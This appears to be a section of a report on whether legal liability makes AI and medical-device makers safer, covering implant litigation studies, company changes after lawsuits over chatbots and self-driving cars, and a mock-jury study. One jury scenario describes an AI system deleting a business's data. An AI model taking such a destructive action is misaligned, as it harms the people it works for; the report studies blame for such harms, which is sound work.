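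Galasso and Luo compared patent applications from 1985 to 1995 for implants and for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the two types involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to implant patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad, so a lack of materials explains the fall better than a drop in demand does. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

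Galasso and Luo put the value of the missing devices at $4.1bn a year or more. They did not measure or subtract any injuries those devices might have caused, so their study cannot show whether patients were better or worse off.

Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found that after lawsuits over a type of medical device, both the sued firms and their rivals introduced fewer new products of that type. Their patenting did not slow down, and other types of device were unaffected. The paper has the same limitation as the earlier one, because a count of new products does not show whether the firms held back dangerous products or useful ones.

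Galasso and Luo expect the implant problem to recur in AI and robotics, where one large supplier serves many small companies. If a start-up's medical chatbot injures people and the start-up goes bankrupt, the victims will seek compensation from the developer of the underlying model, which might then decide that medical customers are not worth the risk.

### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

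Several AI companies changed or discontinued products after an accident or a lawsuit. The timing alone does not show that liability was the reason, because regulators, journalists and investors were often pressing for the same changes.

| Company's decision | Legal claim beforehand | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Uber stopped its self-driving tests in March 2018 and sold the business in December 2020 | Settlement with Herzberg's family, March 2018 | Arizona's ban on its tests, heavy losses, the pandemic |
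| General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, December 2024 | Settlement of $8m to $12m with the injured woman | California's suspension of its permit, costs above $10bn, competition |
| OpenAI launched parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | Press coverage, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024, and several others | A new California law, a Senate bill, a federal inquiry |
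| Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, by February 2026 | The *Benavides* verdict, August 2025 | The state's threat to suspend its sales licence |

Of these cases, OpenAI's had the shortest gap between a lawsuit and a safety change. The company promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them 34 days later. Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's, limit the hours of use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of self-harm. The lawsuit probably determined the timing, but it also caused much of the bad publicity. Meta announced parental controls for its own chatbots that October, after Reuters had reported that its internal rules allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta was not facing a lawsuit like the Raines' at the time, so pressure from publicity and regulators can evidently be enough to prompt such changes.

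Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, days after two more families sued. Almost a year later, it announced a much more drastic change, a ban on open-ended chats. The announcement came about two weeks after California passed a law on companion chatbots, and the day after senators introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors. The lawsuits therefore explain the first step well, but the second looks more like preparation for regulation. Judge Conway's refusal to dismiss Garcia's case in May 2025 may also have contributed to the ban, since it made a large award more likely.

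Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming legal and operational problems (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also mentions serious revenue problems, so liability was at most part of the cause. The bankruptcy creates a new risk for users because the company can now sell their private conversations. Forty attorneys general want any buyer to respect users' decisions to opt out (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). The company has 2.1 million American accounts whose owners gave an age under 18.

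Tesla stopped marketing its cars with the name "Autopilot" in California more because of a regulator than because of the jury. It appealed against the *Benavides* verdict and kept the name. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla then dropped the name from its marketing there. It also had a commercial motive, because in January it had stopped including the basic steering feature with new cars, which gave buyers a reason to subscribe to its more expensive system.

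Liability explains even less of what Uber and Cruise did. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family when it resumed testing in December 2018, this time with two employees in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking left on. By then investigators were examining its earlier decisions to use one operator and to switch that braking off, and Uber needed Pennsylvania's permission to test there. General Motors settled with the woman whom a Cruise taxi dragged for about 0.1% of what it had spent on Cruise.

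When a settlement requires specific changes, there is no need to guess why the company made them. Meta's August 2026 agreements with the states require numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October made many of the same accusations, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). It is too early to know whether Meta's changes have made children safer.

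### How jurors divide the blame

A company's incentive to be careful also depends on how much blame juries will assign it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four written scenarios: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data.

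The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last round they also learned how the law would turn their percentages into money.

About 36% of the participants blamed the AI itself at least once. One of them assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was not an option, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. On a loss of $100,000, a deployer that answered for its AI's share would owe $55,000 under the first split but only $30,000 under the second. The victim's compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000, and she might never collect the user's part.

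Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to describe the AI's share of the blame shifting to the victim or the user. Some of it shifted this way in 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI (73%), but counting all of these as leakage assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share. If jurors may instead increase everyone's share in proportion, only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) count as leakage. The study also can't rule out that some participants simply changed their minds, because no comparison group judged the accidents twice without hearing about the AI's legal status.

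The last round tested "liability cliffs", thresholds at which a small change in fault greatly changes the damages owed. At some cliffs the victim recovers nothing, and at others one company becomes liable for the whole award, including the shares of defendants who cannot pay. Jurors who know about a cliff might adjust their fault percentages to help the victim. The table shows how much more often participants chose percentages on the side that favored the victim when they knew about the cliff.

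| Rule | Where the cliff is | Effect in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Comparative negligence with a 50% bar | A victim with 50% of the fault or more gets nothing | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Joint and several liability | A company with any fault can owe the whole award | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
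| Joint and several liability from 51% | A company with at least 51% of the fault can owe the whole award | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

None of the four effects is statistically significant. Together they average 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6, so there may be a small effect. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a cliff after participants learned of it, and one of those changes hurt the victim. None of the participants who made these changes mentioned the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save her compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

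Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable without leading jurors to invent fault. Under such a rule, Tesla could have owed up to the whole $129m loss in *Benavides* instead of a third of it. The rule would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts. The study's participants also read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together.

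### How developers respond to liability

In *AI devices and liability*, a laboratory experiment by Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre (2024), participants played an AI provider, a manufacturer and a consumer. Making the provider and manufacturer liable reduced their misconduct, and making consumers liable led them to supervise a partly autonomous device more closely. This is direct evidence for the theory that liability encourages care, but people playing developers in a laboratory do not face real rivals, investors or launch dates.

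Mathematical models can include rivals. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one company supplies a model to several competing businesses, which pay for its accidents and can buy extra safety training. When they do, the amount of training is proportional to

b^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost of the accidents that training could prevent and β measures how quickly extra data reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents multiplies the training data by √2, or about 1.4, and cuts these accidents by 29%. The supplier may still do too little safety work, because its fees do not capture the full benefit to its customers. Tsoy finds similar results when the supplier is liable too. The model deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes.

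Other models reach different answers because they start from different assumptions. Langlais and Li (2025) modeled a monopoly that makes robots with both autonomous and human-driven modes, and found that strict liability throughout was never the best rule for output and autonomy. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, concluded that businesses using AI should be liable only if that makes them monitor it, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves. These results depend on assumptions about how companies behave, which the models cannot test.

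Researchers have interviewed buyers of AI more than its developers. Some interviewees in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) worried about lawsuits or losing their professional licence, and several preferred to use AI for low-stakes administrative work. Liability may therefore affect where organisations use AI before it affects how developers build it.

Experience in computer security is mixed. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks negligence law has encouraged better testing there and could do the same for AI, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan expects liability to similarly discourage frontier developers from investigating new risks, though this is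 a prediction rather than a measured effect.

No published study has measured how much any AI developer spends on safety because of liability, or whether an AI product injures fewer people because its maker can be sued. No one has compared safety spending under negligence with spending under strict liability at real AI companies. These effects are hard to measure because developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, and the worst accidents that liability is supposed to prevent have not happened.

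The EU's new product liability directive may soon provide a test, because products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 will stay under the old rules. That is a sharp cutoff, like the 18-year limit on manufacturers' liability for small planes in the US. Researchers could compare injuries on either side of it, but they would need records of harm that hardly exist for chatbots. Developers also update their systems so often that few products may stay under the old rules for long.
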